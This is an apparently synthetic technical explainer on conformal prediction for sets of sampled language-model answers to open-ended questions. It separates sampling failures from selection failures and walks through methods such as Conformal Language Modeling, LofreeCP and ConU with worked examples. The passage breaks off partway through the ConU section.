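# Sampling failure in sets of answers from language models to open-ended questions

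## Sampled answers, prediction sets and the two ways they fail

A large language model writes an answer by drawing one piece of text at a time from a probability distribution that depends on the question. Because the draws are random, repeated runs on the same question can produce different answers, and a correct answer may appear in only some of the runs. In set-valued prediction, the system samples several answers, discards those with the least support from the model, and shows the user the rest. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, provides a rule for how much to discard and a bound on how often the remaining set will lack a correct answer.

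Statisticians first derived that bound for problems where every possible answer can be checked, such as sorting images into known classes. Open-ended questions have no complete list of possible answers, so the system can choose only among those the model produced. A set can therefore lack a correct answer either because the model never produced one or because the filter removed it. Researchers call the first a sampling failure and the second a selection failure, and both count as miscoverage.

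The sampling budget, M, is the maximum number of answers the system draws for one question. All the answers it draws form the candidate set. Those that pass the filter form the prediction set, which the user sees.

### One question, five samples

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) includes this trivia question among the worked examples in one of its prompts: which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930? The answer is Sinclair Lewis. A plausible wrong answer is Upton Sinclair, another American novelist.

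Suppose the model answers the question five times, and the filter scores each answer as one minus its share of the five samples, so that rarer answers score higher. The filter drops every answer that scores above 0.7. The table shows three possible outcomes, using invented samples.

| Five samples | Scores | Prediction set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair Lewis three times, Upton Sinclair twice | 0.4 and 0.6 | Sinclair Lewis, Upton Sinclair | Correct answer kept |
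| Sinclair Lewis once, Upton Sinclair four times | 0.8 and 0.2 | Upton Sinclair | Selection failure |
| Upton Sinclair four times, Ernest Hemingway once | 0.2 and 0.8 | Upton Sinclair | Sampling failure |

Both failures leave the user with the same set, so the user cannot tell from it which one occurred. However, they require different remedies. A looser threshold would bring Sinclair Lewis back after a selection failure. After a sampling failure, it would only add Ernest Hemingway, so the system needs more samples or a better model.

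All three outcomes involve hallucination, the usual word for fluent model output that is false. When the filter keeps the correct answer, it can keep a hallucinated one too. In the selection failure, the model produced the correct answer, but the filter kept a hallucination instead. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, found that models often produce both correct and hallucinated answers to the same question. Across their datasets, the share of questions with a correct answer somewhere among 20 samples was generally higher than the share on which the model's single most likely answer was correct. In the sampling failure, every answer is a hallucination, and the wrong answer looks well supported because four of the five agree.

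The set that holds both Sinclair Lewis and Upton Sinclair counts as a success because the guarantee requires only that a set contain at least one correct member, and it does not limit the number of wrong ones. Quach and colleagues illustrate their method with three generated reports on one chest X-ray. Two of the reports describe findings that are not there (an edema in one, hilar congestion in the other) and only the third is acceptable, but a set of all three would satisfy the guarantee. Li and colleagues point out that a user who wants a single answer can always take the member with the highest confidence, but the guarantee does not ensure that this member is correct.

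### Deciding what counts as correct

The admission function A(y*, ŷ) compares a sampled answer ŷ with a reference answer y* and returns 1 if ŷ is admissible and 0 if it is not. A sampling failure occurs when no answer in the candidate set is admissible. A selection failure occurs when the candidate set contains an admissible answer but the prediction set does not.

For short answers, an exact match may be enough. Quach and colleagues accepted a trivia answer only if it matched an annotated reference, ignoring articles, capitalisation and punctuation. Longer or looser answers need some measure of meaning. By default, *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to rate the similarity of two sentences and accepted any answer that scored above 0.6 against the reference. Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *MiRD*, used the same kind of rule with a default threshold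 of 0.7. There is no theoretical reason to prefer either threshold, but the choice changes the measured failure rates.

Another way to compare a sampled answer with the reference is to test for entailment, using a classifier for natural language inference that labels whether one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A strict two-way test requires the sampled answer and the reference to imply each other. Despite its name, the "bi-entailment" test used by Hu and colleagues requires implication in only one direction, with no contradiction in either. If the reference is "Sinclair Lewis", an answer such as "an American novelist" could pass because it follows from the reference and does not contradict it, although it hardly answers the question.

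A third approach uses a second language model to judge the sampled answer, given the question and the reference. The radiology experiment by Quach and colleagues comes close to this. They ran an automatic labeller for 14 medical conditions on both the generated report and the radiologist's report, and admitted the generated one only if all 14 labels agreed. Such a judge can accept correct answers whose wording would fail a string match, but its mistakes become part of the definition of correctness. Quach and colleagues consider real users, or a majority vote of human annotators, the most reliable admission function, though often a costly one.

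The guarantee applies to the rule the researcher picks for accepting answers. If that rule accepts false answers, a "covered" question may have no true answer in its set. A rule that is too strict does less harm, provided that every answer it accepts would also pass the proper but unavailable rule. Any set that contains an answer acceptable to the strict rule then contains one acceptable to the proper rule, so an upper bound on miscoverage under the strict rule also holds under the proper one. Quach and colleagues prove this for their method and give word-for-word matching as an example of a strict rule. Using a strict rule leads to larger sets and more apparent failures.

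The admission function needs the reference answer, so it is available only on questions whose answers the researcher already knows. At deployment the filter has to work from the samples alone. Both Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues therefore group the samples by meaning, which requires comparing samples with each other and not with any reference. Li and colleagues put two answers in one group when an inference classifier finds that each entails the other. Hu and colleagues then score every answer by its group:

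score of an answer = 1 − (number of samples in its group ÷ M)

This is a nonconformity score, the general name for a number that is higher when the model supports an answer less. Without grouping, the filter can drop correct answers. If the five samples were "Sinclair Lewis", "Lewis", "It was Sinclair Lewis" and "Upton Sinclair" twice, a filter that compared raw strings would give each of the three correct answers a score of 0.8 and drop them all at a threshold of 0.7. Grouping gives the three a joint score of 0.4, so the filter keeps them.

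The frequency score does not need the model's internal probabilities, so it works even with commercial systems that return only text. However, it favors answers that the model gives consistently, and these can be wrong. It is also coarse, because with five samples a sampled answer can score only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so many questions have tied scores.

### Split conformal prediction on a multiple-choice exam

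The threshold of 0.7 above was arbitrary. Split conformal prediction sets it from data. The method is called "split" because it uses a fresh calibration set of N questions with known answers, separate from the data used to build the model and its score. It is easiest to follow on a multiple-choice exam, where the model assigns a probability to each option. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the following version for classification.

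1. Fix a nonconformity score. Here it is one minus the model's probability for an option.
2. On each of the N calibration questions, compute the score of the correct option. The wrong options play no part in this step.
3. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate that the user will tolerate.
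4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈1,001 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈800.8⌉ = 801. If the 801st score is 0.85, the system keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If nothing distinguishes the new question from the 1,000 calibration questions, and there are no ties, its correct option's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when the scores of all the correct options are ranked from lowest to highest. It falls below the 801st calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first 801 places, which happens with probability 801/1,001, or about 0.8002. The correct option is always on the list, and the system keeps it exactly when its score does not exceed the threshold, so with this rank the set contains the correct option with probability at least 0.8.

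For example, with four calibration questions and α = 0.2, the rank is four, so the threshold is the highest of the four scores. The new question fails only if its score is the highest of all five, which has a one in five chance of happening.

The N+1 accounts for the new question. Without it, the 80 per cent point of the 1,000 scores would be rank 800, and 800/1,001 is 0.7992, slightly below the target. With the correction, and when there are no ties, coverage (the probability that the set contains the correct answer) lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(N+1). With ties, the lower limit still holds, but coverage can exceed the upper one. If α is below 1/(N+1), the required rank exceeds N, so no calibration score is high enough to be the threshold. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity and keep every option.

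The only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration questions and the new question would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source satisfy it, but so do some dependent draws, such as questions drawn without replacement from one finite pool. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it as weaker than independence and as the property on which conformal prediction fundamentally depends. It is still a restriction, since calibrating on trivia questions gives no guarantee for medical questions. Quach and colleagues make the stronger assumption that prompts are independent, and they exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on the ones before it.

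The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if the scores were random noise, the set would be a random selection of options just large enough to reach the target coverage. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports that standard conformal sets on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark with four options per question, held between 2.07 and 2.56 options on average, depending on the model. On the computer security questions at α = 0.05, even the paper's refined method kept about 3.7 of the four options, so the sets were valid but of little use.

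### Where sampling breaks the argument

On an open question, step 4 would require the system to score every possible text and keep those that score below the threshold. Quach and colleagues call this intractable for language models because the number of possible outputs is unbounded and the only practical way to explore them is sampling or approximate search. The filter therefore runs only over the M sampled answers.

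The first difficulty appears in step 2, calibration, which requires the score of the correct answer. If the candidate set contains several admissible answers, the natural choice is the lowest of their scores, because the prediction set contains an admissible answer exactly when it contains the lowest-scoring one. But if the candidate set for a question contains no admissible answer, that question has no score, and a calibration set of N questions yields fewer than N scores. Li and colleagues give this as the reason that the standard method does not apply directly to open-ended generation.

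If no sample matches a calibration question's reference answer, a researcher could assign that answer a score by convention. Under the frequency rule, its share is zero, so its score is 1, higher than any sampled answer can get. A researcher could also drop the question. The methods developed since 2023 differ largely in how they handle such questions.

No choice of score can fix the second difficulty. The proof relied on the set containing the correct option exactly when that option's score is at or below the threshold, which is true only if the correct option is among the candidates. For a sampled set, this means the model must first have produced an admissible answer. The argument about ranks still holds for any exchangeable list of scores, but it no longer guarantees how often the set contains a correct answer, which is what the user wants to know. A reference answer could have an excellent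 score and a respectable probability under the model and still be missing from the five answers drawn.

When α is very small, the convention is to keep everything. On the exam, keeping all the options is guaranteed to succeed, but with sampled answers, keeping the whole candidate set can fail because it may contain no admissible answer.

Sampling failure depends more on whether the system samples the answers or lists them than on whether the question looks like an exam question. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) treats multiple choice by sampling M responses and counting each one as a vote for an option. The correct option can therefore go unsampled even though it is printed in the question, and the paper derives a lower bound on the achievable risk that results from the finite number of samples. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* describes an attempt to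 adapt the sampling procedure of Quach and colleagues to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Because there were so few possible responses, the procedure risked returning an empty set, and a change meant to reduce that risk produced sets that were not valid.

### The miscoverage identity

The two ways to fail add up in a simple manner, which Hu and colleagues take as the starting point of their method:

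P(miscoverage) = P(sampling failure) + P(selection failure given sampling success) × P(sampling success)

The identity follows from the law of total probability. Every question ends in either sampling failure or sampling success, so the chance of miscoverage is the probability of sampling failure times the chance of miscoverage given sampling failure, plus the probability of sampling success times the chance of miscoverage given sampling success. The filter only removes answers, so if the candidate set has no admissible answer, neither does the prediction set, and the chance of miscoverage given sampling failure is exactly 1. Given sampling success, miscoverage is the same as selection failure.

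The identity holds for any filter that only removes answers, whatever the score and the method of setting the threshold. It does not require exchangeability. It would fail for a system that could add an answer after sampling, for example from a search engine. The identity does not determine the size of either term, and bounding the terms separately requires assumptions.

We will compare the methods on a hypothetical example with 1,000 calibration questions and a fixed sampling budget. The model produced at least one admissible answer within the budget on 900 questions and none on the other 100. The tolerated error rate is α = 0.2, and no two scores are equal.

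A filter that removes nothing misses the 100 questions without an admissible answer and covers the other 900, so its miscoverage on these questions is 10 per cent. Any other filter returns a subset of the same answers. Removing answers cannot turn a miss into a success, and it may turn a success into a miss. So no filter can miss fewer than 100 of these questions, even if it recognises every admissible answer. An error rate of 5 per cent would allow at most 50 misses, which is impossible on these questions without changing the model or drawing more samples. Li and colleagues build their method around this limit.

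A target of 20 per cent is within reach, but the sampling failures have already used up half of it. The user can tolerate 200 misses in all, which leaves 100 for the filter, and those 100 must come out of the 900 questions where sampling succeeded. The filter may therefore fail on at most one in nine of them, about 11.1 per cent. If instead someone set the filter to fail on 20 per cent of the 900, apparently in keeping with the target, it would miss 180 of them. Added to the 100 sampling failures, that makes 280 misses and a total error rate of 28 per cent:

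0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.28

These figures describe only these 1,000 questions. The next 1,000 from the same source might include 92 sampling failures or 113. Any claim about unseen questions requires a guarantee, and researchers in this field use two kinds.

### Marginal and high-probability guarantees

The rank argument from the multiple-choice exam gives a marginal guarantee, meaning that the 80 per cent is an average over the random choice of both the new question and the 1,000 calibration questions. If many teams each collected their own calibration set and set their own threshold, coverage averaged over all the teams would be at least 80 per cent. But a team whose calibration questions happened to be easier than usual would set its threshold too low, and its users would get less than 80 per cent coverage for as long as the team kept that threshold.

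A team's long-run coverage depends on which calibration set it happens to draw. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this coverage, which they credit to Vladimir Vovk. If the questions are independent and there are no ties, it is a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − l and l, where l is (N+1)α rounded down. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.2, l is 200, and the resulting Beta(801, 200) distribution has a mean of 0.8002 and a standard deviation of about 0.0126. Most teams would therefore have a true coverage between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent, and nearly half would be slightly below 80 per cent. For α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent with 1,000 calibration points, a number they consider sufficient for most purposes.

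A high-probability guarantee limits the share of unlucky teams. Quach and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting procedure's true coverage is at least 1 − α (they write ε for the error rate α). Their experiments use δ = 0.05, so at most one team in 20 would get a procedure that misses its target. Many papers call such guarantees PAC-style, after the "probably approximately correct" framework in learning theory, where "probably" corresponds to δ and "approximately" to α. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) describes such prediction sets as conformal prediction viewed through that framework.

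The stronger statement requires larger sets and stronger assumptions. In the multiple-choice example, the same family of Beta distributions shows that a team must move its threshold from the 801st score to roughly the 822nd to be 95 per cent sure of a true coverage of at least 80 per cent. The average coverage then rises to about 82 per cent, and the sets grow. Both Quach and colleagues and *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* assume independent draws from one distribution, whereas the marginal argument needs only exchangeability. Which kind of guarantee suits a given use depends on how much harm a bad calibration set would do. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years has more reason to care about δ than a research group that averages its results over hundreds of random splits of the data.

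Neither kind of guarantee applies to a particular question. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90 per cent of people belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. If the prediction sets always succeed for group A and never for group B, a guarantee of 90 per cent coverage holds overall but doesn't help anyone in group B. Without further assumptions, it is impossible in general to guarantee coverage for every individual input. In the 1,000-question example, the 100 sampling failures might be all the questions about, say, obscure chemistry. A user who asked only about that subject would then get sets with no correct answer, even though the system as a whole stayed within its stated error rate.

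## 2023: calibrating when to stop sampling

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so Quach and colleagues calibrated the sampling procedure. Their method, Conformal Language Modeling (CLM), appeared in June 2023 and at the ICLR 2024 conference. It draws answers one at a time and uses calibrated thresholds to decide which to keep and when to stop.

### Draw, reject or keep, stop

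CLM relies on three scores. The quality of an answer is the probability that the model gives it, adjusted for length. Its similarity to another answer is their ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The third score rates the confidence that the whole set contains an admissible answer. Each score has its own threshold, and the algorithm repeats these steps for each question:

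1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality is below λ₂.
3. Reject it if its similarity to any answer already kept is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the set's confidence has reached λ₃.
5. Stop in any case after k_max draws, counting the rejected ones. This cap is the sampling budget, M.

The simplest confidence score is the number of answers drawn. If every draw independently had the same known chance of being admissible, say 0.3, the chance that k draws all fail would be 0.7 to the power k. This first falls below 0.2 at five draws, so a user who tolerates 20 per cent error would always draw five. In practice the chance of an admissible answer is unknown and varies from question to question, so Quach and colleagues also tried two scores based on quality, MAX (the highest quality in the set) and SUM (the total).

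The table traces the method with SUM on the question about the Nobel laureate named Sinclair. The quality scores are invented, and the thresholds are λ₁ = 0.6, λ₂ = 0.05 and λ₃ = 0.6.

| Draw | Answer | Quality | Highest similarity to a kept answer | Decision | Set confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upton Sinclair | 0.35 | none kept yet | Keep | 0.35 |
| 2 | Upton Sinclair | 0.35 | 1.0 | Reject as a duplicate | 0.35 |
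| 3 | Ernest Hemingway | 0.02 | not checked | Reject for low quality | 0.35 |
| 4 | Sinclair Lewis | 0.30 | 0.5 | Keep and stop | 0.65 |

Other thresholds would have excluded the correct answer. With λ₂ at 0.32, the algorithm would reject "Sinclair Lewis" for low quality, and with λ₁ at 0.4, it would reject it for sharing a word with "Upton Sinclair". Both are selection failures. With λ₃ at 0.3, the algorithm would stop after the first draw, before the model had produced an admissible answer. This is technically a sampling failure, but a higher λ₃ would fix it, whereas no threshold can help when all k_max draws are wrong.

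### Testing every triple of thresholds

The split conformal quantile sets a single threshold and relies on loosening that threshold never turning a success into a failure. CLM has three thresholds, and loosening one of them can cause a failure. Lowering the quality threshold lets more answers into the set, which can push the SUM score past λ₃ sooner and end sampling before the model produces the correct answer.

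Quach and colleagues therefore used *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a framework for prediction models in general that does not have these restrictions. Each triple of thresholds has its own null hypothesis, which is that the triple's true error rate is above the tolerated rate ε (the α of the earlier examples). The researcher has to reject this hypothesis to approve the triple.

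The evidence comes from the calibration set. The researcher runs the algorithm on each of the N calibration questions and records a loss of 1 if the resulting set has no admissible answer, and 0 otherwise. The p-value is the probability of getting so few losses, or fewer, if the true error rate were exactly ε:

p = P(Binomial(N, ε) ≤ number of losses)

With 1,000 questions and ε = 0.2, a triple exactly at the limit would have 200 losses on average. A triple with 190 losses has a p-value of about 0.23, which is weak evidence that it meets the target. With 178 losses the p-value is about 0.04, which is enough to approve it if δ, the accepted chance of a wrong approval, is 0.05.

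Those figures are for a single triple. Ten values for each of the three thresholds give 1,000 triples, and if all of them were bad, as many as 50 could be expected to pass at the 5 per cent level by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of triples. To pass, a triple needs a p-value below 0.00005, which means about 150 losses or fewer.

Fixed sequence testing is less wasteful. The researcher orders the triples before looking at the test data, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first that fails. The researcher doesn't need to divide δ among the triples, because a bad triple can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. Any order is valid, but a poor one may end the testing early. Quach and colleagues order theirs with a procedure called Pareto Testing. It uses part of the calibration data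 to discard triples that do worse than some other triple on both error and efficiency, ranks the rest from most to least likely to pass, and then tests them on the remaining data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved triple has a true error rate of at most ε, so the researcher can choose any of them, even using the same data. Quach and colleagues choose the one with the lowest combination of average set size and excess sampling, the share of draws made after the first admissible answer. In one of their news examples, about the footballer Jordon Ibe, the first summary was admissible but sampling continued until the ninth, so eight of the nine draws were excess.

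In symbols, the high-probability guarantee described earlier is:

P( P(the prediction set contains an admissible answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over calibration sets, and the inner one is over new questions. The proof uses hypothesis tests instead of the rank argument, so CLM is not strictly a form of conformal prediction, despite its name, as Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) note in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*.

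### The null outcome

If none of the k_max answers drawn for a calibration question is admissible, the question counts as a loss under every triple. This happens for 100 questions in the 1,000-question example, so every triple has at least 100 losses. At ε = 0.2, a single triple can pass with up to 178 losses, so at most 78 can come from stopping too early or rejecting an admissible answer.

Sampling failed on 100 of the 1,000 questions, so every triple has at least 100 losses and none can pass at ε = 0.05. Even at ε = 0.1, which matches the observed rate of sampling failure, the best possible p-value is about 0.5, because a true error rate of 0.1 would produce 100 losses on average. The lowest ε at which any triple could pass is about 11.7 per cent, and only a triple with no further losses would pass there.

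When no triple passes, CLM returns null instead of a setting. For each k_max, Quach and colleagues describe a range of useful error targets. The strictest is the error rate when the system keeps all k_max answers, and the loosest is the error rate of a single answer, since a user who tolerates that rate doesn't need a set. A larger k_max extends the range towards stricter targets, as long as the model is likely enough to produce good answers in the extra draws. If it isn't, the guarantee is still valid, but there may be no setting that meets the target.

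*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) states a stricter limit, that CLM and similar methods give valid sets only for coverage up to the model's few-shot accuracy. If that means the accuracy of a single answer, the limit is too low, because CLM can reach any coverage that k_max draws allow, less a margin for statistical uncertainty. The underlying objection is still fair, because CLM cannot account for answers that the model has not yet produced.

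Null also applies to the whole task, so a hospital that asked for 5 per cent error and got null would have no setting for any of its questions, even if most were easy. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) describes a method that can decline individual questions when its stopping rule calls for more samples than the budget allows, and reports lower abstention rates than CLM.

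CLM's guarantee covers the sum of sampling and selection failures without separating them. A triple with 170 losses gets the same p-value whether 160 of them are sampling failures or only 100 are. Loosening the thresholds, even enough to keep every answer, could recover at most 10 questions in the first case and 70 in the second. A researcher can tell which case applies by checking all k_max answers to each calibration question.

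### Trivia, news summaries and chest X-rays

Quach and colleagues tested CLM on three tasks, with a cap of 20 draws and δ = 0.05. LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset with 32 worked examples in its prompt and no documents to consult. They fine-tuned a T5-XL model with about three billion parameters to summarise articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and counted a summary as admissible if its ROUGE-L score against a human summary was at least 0.35. They also trained a small system, an image encoder joined to GPT-2 small, to write reports on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. All three models are weak by current standards, so the absolute set sizes are a poor guide to those of newer models.

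Each of 100 trials used 10 per cent of the data to order the triples, 20 per cent to test them and 70 per cent to measure the results. For trivia, the tests used about 2,900 questions. The average error rate was often close to the target and never exceeded it, as the theory predicts. However, an average over trials does not directly show that at most one calibration set in 20 misses the target.

The baseline FIRST-K calibrates only the number of samples and rejects none of them. A method from October 2025 returned to calibrating that number alone. On trivia, MAX and SUM each produced sets less than half the size of FIRST-K's, averaged over the useful targets. On the longer texts, FIRST-K's sets were competitive in size. MAX generally wasted the fewest samples. Unlike FIRST-K, MAX and SUM need the model's probabilities.

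These comparisons cover only the targets that CLM could reach, so they do not show how often CLM would return null for a user's target. Kladny and colleagues report some figures from a re-run at a fixed error rate of 30 per cent. They used the SUM score, 600 calibration questions, 300 repetitions and a smaller trivia model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

| Task | Average set size, cap of 20 | Calibrations ending in null, cap of 20 | Calibrations ending in null, cap of 10 |
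|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| News summaries | 6.7 | 2.3% | 20.7% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 14.4 | 24.0% | 81.7% |

A radiologist would gain little from a set of 14 reports when up to 30 per cent of such sets are allowed to lack an acceptable one. Halving the cap on draws to ten made most of the radiology calibrations fail, because fewer X-rays had an acceptable report within that limit.

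The comparison puts CLM at a slight disadvantage. Kladny and colleagues wanted a marginal guarantee, so they converted CLM's two-level guarantee into one. If bad calibration sets occur with probability δ, and we assume their prediction sets always fail, the overall error is at most ε + δ − εδ. For this bound to equal 30 per cent with δ = 0.05, CLM has to meet an ε of about 26 per cent. They searched for the best combination of ε and δ, but CLM still had to meet a stricter limit than 30 per cent. A larger calibration set would also reduce the number of nulls, but it takes a lot of work if people must judge the answers, because CLM needed a verdict on all 20 reports for each X-ray during calibration. Kladny and colleagues' method needed about four, because it stops checking at the first admissible report.

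In the examples from Quach and colleagues, whether sampling fails can also depend heavily on the admission function. For an article about boat debris found off Oregon, CLM kept eight summaries from 19 draws, and only the last was admissible. With a cap of 18, this would have been a sampling failure. CLM also kept the 16th summary, which has almost the same content as the 19th, that the debris may come from the 2011 tsunami in Japan and that biologists see little environmental threat. The 16th did not count as admissible because a few words of difference lowered its ROUGE-L score.

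The opposite error occurred with one X-ray. Sampling ended with the third report, which was counted as correct, but Quach and colleagues point out that it places scarring in the right lung instead of the left. The automatic labeller does not distinguish left from right, so the set counts as covered even though its only "correct" report contains a mistake. An extension of CLM partly addresses this by highlighting individual sentences that pass a separately calibrated confidence threshold. In this example, it highlighted several accurate sentences but not the one about scarring.

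### A later test on logic programs

In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) applied CLM to spatial puzzles that take several steps of reasoning. Each puzzle describes where objects lie relative to one another, and the task is to find the relation between two of them. Llama 3.1 8B translated each puzzle into a logic program, which the solver clingo then used to work out the answer.

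The admission function accepted any program that clingo could parse. This check needs no reference answer and can run at deployment. But a program can have valid syntax and still place an object on the wrong side. The guarantee therefore bounds how often the set lacks a program that parses, and calibration may count a puzzle as a success even if the model never produces a correct program for it.

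Accuracy on one-step puzzles was 80 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for a baseline that generated one program per puzzle. There was no baseline that drew several programs without calibration, so some of this gain may come simply from having several attempts. On five-step puzzles, accuracy was 65 per cent after calibration on a mixture of one- to five-step puzzles and 50 per cent after calibration on one-step puzzles alone, although the example puzzles in the prompt also differed.

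On 15-step puzzles accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, against zero for the baseline. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when test questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, and which here guarantees only valid syntax. The result shows that the guarantee offers little protection when users ask harder questions than the calibration set contains. Kaur and colleagues had 200 puzzles of each length and did not repeat the experiment to estimate random variation, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

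### Calibrating the distribution of answers

CLM calibrates a procedure that builds a set of answers. Despite its similar name, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, June 2026) proposes calibrating the probability distribution from which the system draws a single answer. Its guarantee limits how often that answer contains a false claim.

A second model rates its confidence in each claim of an answer, given that the earlier claims are true. The answer's score is the product of these ratings, so three claims rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of about 0.65. The system draws only from answers that score at least τ, a threshold set by calibration.

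For some questions, the model may produce no answer that passes the threshold. Emmenegger and colleagues add an abstention, a response such as "I don't know", with a fixed prior probability β. Abstentions always pass the threshold and count as free of false claims. Suppose β = 0.1 and six of the model's 20 answers pass, two of them with a false claim. The six share a weight of 0.9 × 6/20 = 0.27, and the abstention has 0.10. After the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the system abstains with probability 0.10/0.37, or about 27 per cent, gives an answer with a false claim about 24 per cent of the time, and gives one with no false claim about 49 per cent of the time. If none of the 20 pass, it always abstains.

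To set τ, the method computes this false-answer probability for each calibration question at every possible threshold. The probability can rise as τ rises, because a stricter threshold may remove a correct answer but keep a false one. The method therefore replaces each value with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one, so that the curve never rises. It then chooses the lowest τ at which the average over the N calibration questions, with a small correction for the new question, is at most α. The guarantee is marginal and assumes only that the questions are exchangeable.

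This removes the null outcome for all but extremely small α, because a high enough threshold makes the system abstain on every question, and abstentions have no loss. When the model has no good answer, the system can abstain on that question without giving up on the whole task. But the decision depends on the second model's score, so a false answer with a high score can still pass.

The experiments used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to write biographies of 682 people and other entities and to solve 500 mathematics problems, with 20 answers per prompt and β = 0.1. They compared the new method with an earlier one that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer. Both methods stayed within their error targets. Once the target required at least 60 per cent of the mathematics answers to be free of false claims, deletion left a very large share of the solutions incomplete, while the new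 method lost far fewer. For biographies, a judging model preferred the deletion method's heavily edited texts on average, because it rated abstentions poorly. The biographies that the new method did produce were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from the deletion method.

The finite-sample guarantee holds when the system builds a pool of 20 samples plus the abstention, as it did during calibration, and draws its answer from that pool. When the system draws from the model's full distribution of answers above the threshold, Emmenegger and colleagues prove the bound only in the limit, as the number of samples per calibration question grows.

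## 2024: methods that assumed a correct answer would be sampled

CLM's most efficient versions require the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide, and its search for thresholds can fail to find any that are valid. In 2024, several groups used a simpler method. They sampled several answers, gave each a nonconformity score, and set one threshold with the rank rule from split conformal prediction, as if the samples were the options in a multiple-choice question.

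When sampling fails on a calibration question, there is no correct answer to score. The earliest of these methods gave such questions an infinite score. Later methods left them out of calibration or assumed that they would not occur, which changes what the methods' guarantees mean.

### LofreeCP: counting repeated answers

*API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced LofreeCP, short for logit-free conformal prediction. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Without them, a researcher could estimate an answer's probability by counting how often it appears, but an estimate within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence would take 9,604 samples per question. Conformal prediction only needs scores that rank answers in a sensible order, so Su and colleagues used the frequencies in about 20 or 30 samples.

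Frequencies from so few samples produce many ties, and a threshold that lands on a tie has to admit every answer with that score. LofreeCP separates tied answers with two more terms:

score = −frequency + λ₁ × normalised entropy − λ₂ × similarity to the most frequent answer

The normalised entropy is 0 when all the samples for a question agree and 1 when they all differ. Suppose two questions each have an answer that appears once in five samples. On the first question the other four samples agree, so the entropy is about 0.31. On the second all five differ, so the entropy is 1. With λ₁ = 0.5 and no similarity term, the first answer scores about −0.04 and the second 0.30, and a threshold between the two keeps only the first. The similarity term separates answers to the same question by favouring those closer in meaning to the most frequent one. On TriviaQA, at an error rate of 20 per cent,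 adding the entropy and similarity terms cut the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

During calibration, LofreeCP records the reference answer's score if that answer is among the samples, and infinity if it is not. In the 1,000-question example, the 100 sampling failures therefore rank last. At α = 0.2 the threshold is the 801st score, which leaves 99 successes above it. With the 100 failures, that makes 199 misses, just under the 200 allowed. This is full calibration, which a method from March 2026 developed into a rule for the lowest error rate a sampled set can reach.

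LofreeCP has no such rule. At α = 0.05 the required rank is 951, which falls among the infinite scores, so the system would keep every sample and still miss about 10 per cent of questions. Su and colleagues state their coverage guarantee without an exception for this case. Their experiments avoid it because they chose error rates separately for each model and dataset, reasoning that models differ in how much they can cover. The strictest target was 20 per cent error for Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, and 57.5 per cent for the weaker Vicuna 7B on WebQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

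At these targets LofreeCP did well for a method that uses only text. With Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA at 20 per cent error, its sets held 2.19 answers on average, against 2.29 for CLM. On WebQuestions at 35 per cent error, CLM's sets were smaller, at 4.54 answers against 5.33. LofreeCP's guarantee is not exact, because of how Su and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂. They tried 41 values of each and picked the best pair on a validation set, using thresholds from the calibration set. The score therefore depends on the calibration set, whereas the rank argument requires a score that is independent of it. With thousands of calibration questions, the effect is probably small.

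### ConU: assuming that every question has a correct sample

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, also worked from text alone. Their score rewards an answer for being frequent and for resembling other frequent answers. If the samples fall into K groups of meanings, then:

score = 1 − λ × frequency − (1 − λ) × (1/K) × sum over the groups of (similarity to the group × frequency of the group)

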